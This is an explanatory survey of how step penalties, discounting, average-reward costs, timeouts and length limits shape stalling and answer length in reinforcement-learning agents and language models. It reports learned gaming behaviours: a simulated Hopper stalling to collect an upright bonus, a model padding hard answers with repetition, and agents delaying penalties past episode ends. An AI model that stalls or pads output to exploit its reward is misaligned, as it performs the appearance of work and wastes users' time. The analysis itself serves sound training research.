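Agents that considered only the immediate cost of a switch scored highest at a cost of 0.02 in all four games. When agents also took future switching costs into account, the results were erratic, with a score of 0 in Hero at η = 0.005 and 19,745 at η = 0.03. Harb and colleagues note that the effect depends on the size of η relative to the state values, so a game with many high rewards needs a larger cost.

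A deliberation cost wouldn't stop an agent from stalling, because the agent incurs no penalty while it follows an option, even one that stands still forever. Hanna and Corrado suggest the thought MDP as an alternative, because an agent in it needs one or more thoughts to switch sub-policies. But the effect of that delay depends on the reward that follows. At γ = 0.9, a one-thought switch lowers the return by 0.1 if the agent then receives a reward of 1, and raises it by 0.1 if the reward is −1, whereas the deliberation cost η lowers the return in both cases.

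### Discounting by steps or by time

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, call the effect of discounting a "length tax". They prove that an extra turn that changes nothing lowers the return by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95, the reduction is 5% of that value. If the value is negative, the extra turn raises the return instead.

If a wrong answer earns 0, discounting doesn't change its reward, so discounting favours shorter successes but gives the agent no reason to cut short a hopeless attempt. A fixed penalty per step gives it a reason to stop.

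A designer can also discount by elapsed time, using Hanna and Corrado's earlier rule, which applies a factor of γ^(1/k) to a thought that takes 1/k of an action's time. Suppose an action takes one second, γ is 0.9 and a model writes 50 tokens per second. Each token then has a discount factor of about 0.998. A thousand tokens take 20 seconds and shrink a later reward to 12% of its size, or to 35% on hardware that is twice as fast. This discounts thinking more realistically, but it doesn't remove the incentive to stall.

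In another possible design, the agent chooses a thought and an action together at every step. Thinking then takes no extra time, so the agent could stall only by choosing actions that achieve nothing.

### Tests of discounting on language models

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token. They trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared them with versions trained without discounting on six mathematics benchmarks. Across 12 comparisons, answers became 13–43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points.

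On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B's answers shrank from 218 to 170 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 91%. On AMC 2023 competition problems, Phi-4's answers shrank from 1,134 to 716 tokens and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. The accuracy gain on AMC is less certain because the test is small.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, minimises the length of correct answers. How close γ must be depends on the problem. If a model can be right 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens or 80% of the time with 100, the longer answer is better only if γ is above about 0.99987.

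They reported the discounted model with the shortest answers among those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's training accuracy. Their results therefore show that a carefully chosen discount can shorten answers with little loss of accuracy, but a discount chosen without this check might do worse. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

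In a further test with Qwen3-1.7B, stronger discounts shortened answers but could reduce accuracy. The strongest discount cut the reward by only 0.00005% per token, or 0.03% for a 600-token answer, which could hardly justify a loss of accuracy. The training algorithm, GRPO, probably amplified the discount because it divides advantages by the spread of rewards within a group. When every answer in a group is right, that spread is very small, so tiny differences due to length can have a large effect.

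Ma and colleagues tested a much stronger discount on agents that complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Their method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each additional check it passes. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, three times each, with and without a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. Discounting lowered the share of test tasks completed from 72% to 68% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 78% to 68% for the 9-billion model, and from 79% to 65% for the 35-billion model.

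| Model and task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes turns that medium and hard tasks need but hardly affects success on easy ones. The smaller model's results fit this, but the 9B model also lost nearly 7 points on easy tasks.

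With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a success 30 turns away counts for only 21% of its value, so it isn't surprising that the losses were larger than in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments. Discounting also did harm when it only affected how successful attempts ranked against each other. In one variant, Ma and colleagues discounted only groups in which every attempt had succeeded, and the two larger models still lost more than 4 points. These models may have learned a general habit of finishing early, which hurt them on harder tasks.

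A low discount factor can also make a model abandon approaches too soon within a single answer. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found that when they heavily discounted the reward for correct answers, the model quickly dropped approaches that didn't immediately lead to a solution, and its accuracy fell. They suggest that training gave too little credit to early steps that helped produce a correct answer later.

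### Pricing time at the average reward

A designer has to choose a step penalty or a discount factor, but an agent can also learn how much to penalize delay from the rewards it receives. If it repeats a task that gives reward R and takes T seconds, its long-run reward rate is ρ = R/T (rho), so it misses out on ρ in reward for each second of delay.

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, used this idea to explain how vigorously animals work. In their model, an animal chooses both an action and how quickly to perform it, weighing the cost of hurrying against the benefit of an earlier reward. Suppose an action that lasts d seconds costs C/d in effort. Together with the missed reward, its total cost is

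C/d + ρd

This is lowest when d = √(C/ρ). If C is 4, the animal should take two seconds when ρ is 1 and one second when ρ is 4, so it should work faster when rewards are plentiful.

Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine in the brain signals this average rate. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defensive behaviour, calls the rate an "opportunity cost for sloth". According to the review, experiments support the idea that dopamine affects vigour in tasks with rewards.

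If ρ is negative, both terms of the total cost fall as d grows, so acting more slowly is always better. The Tennis beginner from earlier loses 0.6 per point on average. If each point takes ten seconds, its reward rate is −0.06 per second. Pausing for ten seconds before each serve halves the loss to 0.03 per second, and never serving reduces it to 0.

Waiting is better than playing only when its reward rate is higher than ρ. Under a rule that takes a point every three seconds from a player who won't serve, the reward rate for waiting is −0.33 per second. This is lower than the beginner's ρ of −0.06, so the beginner should serve.

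With a positive rate, this penalty can make an agent too hasty. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) describes a game with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a fast one takes 10 moves but wins only 60% of the time. Over a long series of games, the fast strategy gets more reward, averaging 0.02 per move compared with 0.01 for the cautious one. In a single game, though, its expected reward is 0.2, compared with 1 for the cautious strategy. If a designer subtracts a fixed penalty for each move, the cautious strategy has the higher expected total for a single game only when the penalty is below about 0.009.

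### Timeouts that look like endings

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes real deadlines from limits that exist only to make training easier. If the program treats a training limit as a true ending, it ignores all later rewards and distorts the agent's estimate of the reward it can expect.

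A penalty for waiting can fail if the program cuts episodes short and ignores the penalties that would have followed. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and acting brings a single penalty of 5. The discounted penalty for waiting forever is 10, so the agent should act. If the program stops each episode after 50 steps and counts nothing afterwards, the penalty for waiting appears to be only 3.95 at the start of an episode, so the agent learns to wait.

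To correct this, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state whenever an episode times out. With this change, the simulated Hopper, trained on episodes of a few hundred steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports clear improvements from this method, particularly for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit. The correction depends on good value estimates, and it doesn't add a penalty for waiting if the task had none.

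When the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and standing still gave 0. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time. Otherwise it stood still, which was the right choice because moving would only have lost reward. An agent that didn't know the remaining time set off even when it couldn't arrive in time.

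An agent that knows the deadline may also learn to delay an action until the episode will end before the penalties arrive. In another of their examples, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every step. Its best plan is to jump on the last step.

Pardo and colleagues also observed stalling in the Hopper. Without discounting or information about the time left, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

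### Length limits and penalties in current training

A token limit can discourage long answers even without an explicit penalty. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Answers grew until many hit the limit, and training accuracy fell. The share of unfinished answers then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the limit starting to act as a penalty.

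Yang and colleagues describe several more deliberate methods:

- ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response above a token limit and tightens the limit over successive rounds of training.
- LCPO states a token budget in the prompt and trains the model to respect it.
- LEASH strengthens its penalty when responses are longer than a target and relaxes it when they are shorter.
- DAPO applies a penalty that grows with the overrun once a response passes a threshold.

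ThinkPrune's zero reward would bring back the incentive to stall if wrong answers earned −1, as in the hypothetical scoring scheme described earlier.

Yeo and colleagues designed a "cosine reward" that favours shorter right answers but penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, to encourage more thinking on hard problems. A separate penalty applies at the token limit. The cosine reward made answer length and training accuracy more stable and improved test results. But with enough training, the model began to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them. The pressure to write more was strongest when accuracy was low, as the theory of delayed losses predicts. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced the padding and improved the results.

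They also found that answers became longer when the reward for being right was lower relative to the reward for being wrong. They call this "trained risk aversion", because the two rewards determine how confident a model must be before answering has a positive expected value. For example, if a right answer earns 1, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 3 raises the accuracy the model needs from 50% to 75%.

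For agents that use tools, designers often limit the number of turns. Ma and colleagues allowed 50 turns per task in AppWorld and applied the same success test whether the agent declared that it had finished or ran out of turns. An agent therefore couldn't avoid a failing score by using up its turns. Without discounting, idle turns didn't lower the agent's return, yet the 4B and 9B models averaged no more than 34 turns even on hard tasks.

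The table compares these remedies when the agent is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail.

| Remedy | When success is likely | When failure is likely | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for each waiting step | Agent acts sooner | Agent acts or quits if the charge is large enough | Rash guesses or quitting |
| Deliberation cost for switching | Agent changes plans less often | Idling within a plan stays free | Sticking with a poor plan |
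| Discounting | Agent finishes sooner | Delay pays if failure has a penalty, and makes no difference if failure earns 0 | Lower success on longer tasks |
| Average reward as the price of time | Agent hurries | Slowness pays if acting earns less per second than waiting | Speed at the expense of success |
| Counting value beyond a training timeout | Later gains count | Later waiting costs count | Errors in the value estimates |
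| Penalty for exceeding a length limit | Agent gives shorter answers | Agent answers before the limit if overrunning costs more than an error | Cutting off useful reasoning |
| Smaller penalty for longer wrong answers | Agent gives shorter answers if length also lowers the reward for being right | Agent writes more | Padding |
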